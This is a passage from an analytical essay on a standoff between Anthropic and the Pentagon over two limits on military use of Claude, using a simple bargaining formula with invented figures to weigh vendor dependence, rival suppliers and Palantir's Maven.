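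But with figures like these, the formula predicts that the vendor will concede, and Anthropic did not concede either. It may have valued the two limits, or its reputation for keeping them, more than the lost business. It may also have expected to win in court. The formula counts only what each side loses from a break, so it does not cover cases where one side prefers a break to an agreement.

This result only partly fits the view that states can overcome a supplier. The government excluded and punished Anthropic and found other suppliers that would sign its new terms, but it never got Anthropic to sign them. The case gives little reason to think a state can make a particular company's engineers do something they refuse to do.

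The Pentagon became less dependent on Anthropic but not on Palantir, whose cooperation it needed to remove Claude from Maven. According to Sankar, planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar has an interest in selling Maven, but even if his figure is ten times too high, the military would lose far more by giving up Maven than by changing the model inside it.

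The case gives less support to the view that nobody ends up in control. That view had some support in March, when the military was fighting with a product its own leader had just called a security risk, though neither the vendor nor the defence secretary had planned this. By October, officials seem to have carried out the change they had ordered, during a war and against the wishes of many users. This is fairly good evidence that an institution's leaders can still change direction, at least when only one component has to be removed.

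### What would have changed without a rival

We can't infer from a single dispute how often vendors get their way. Anthropic, an American company, was up against its own government, which has the largest military budget in the world. The argument was public from the start, which made it harder for either side to back down. The same officials might well have granted a vendor something less visible, such as a small change to an inspection rule.

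The availability of rivals probably mattered most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military's work is worth 100 with Claude and 90 with a rival model, and that a break would cost Anthropic 50. The concession to the vendor is then

(100 − 90 − 50) / 2 = −20

so the vendor should be the one to concede. If no rival existed and the fallback were worth only 40, the figure would be

(100 − 40 − 50) / 2 = 5

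and Anthropic could have got something from the government in spite of the threatened punishment. The government could respond by threatening more. At a loss of 70 for Anthropic, the figure is negative again. But such a threat would be less convincing if carrying it out left commanders with spreadsheets during a war. Even with rivals available, the senior official who threatened Anthropic in February told Axios that there would "have to be an orderly replacement".

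The rivals also had to accept the Pentagon's terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in support of Anthropic in their personal capacities, but their employers supplied the military. If all the leading companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have faced the kind of coalition that Emerson described, but made up of suppliers. The Pentagon could then have accepted the limits, used a weaker open-weight model or tried to compel one of the companies. The designation makes such a coalition less likely, because every other vendor has now seen what can happen to a company that refuses.
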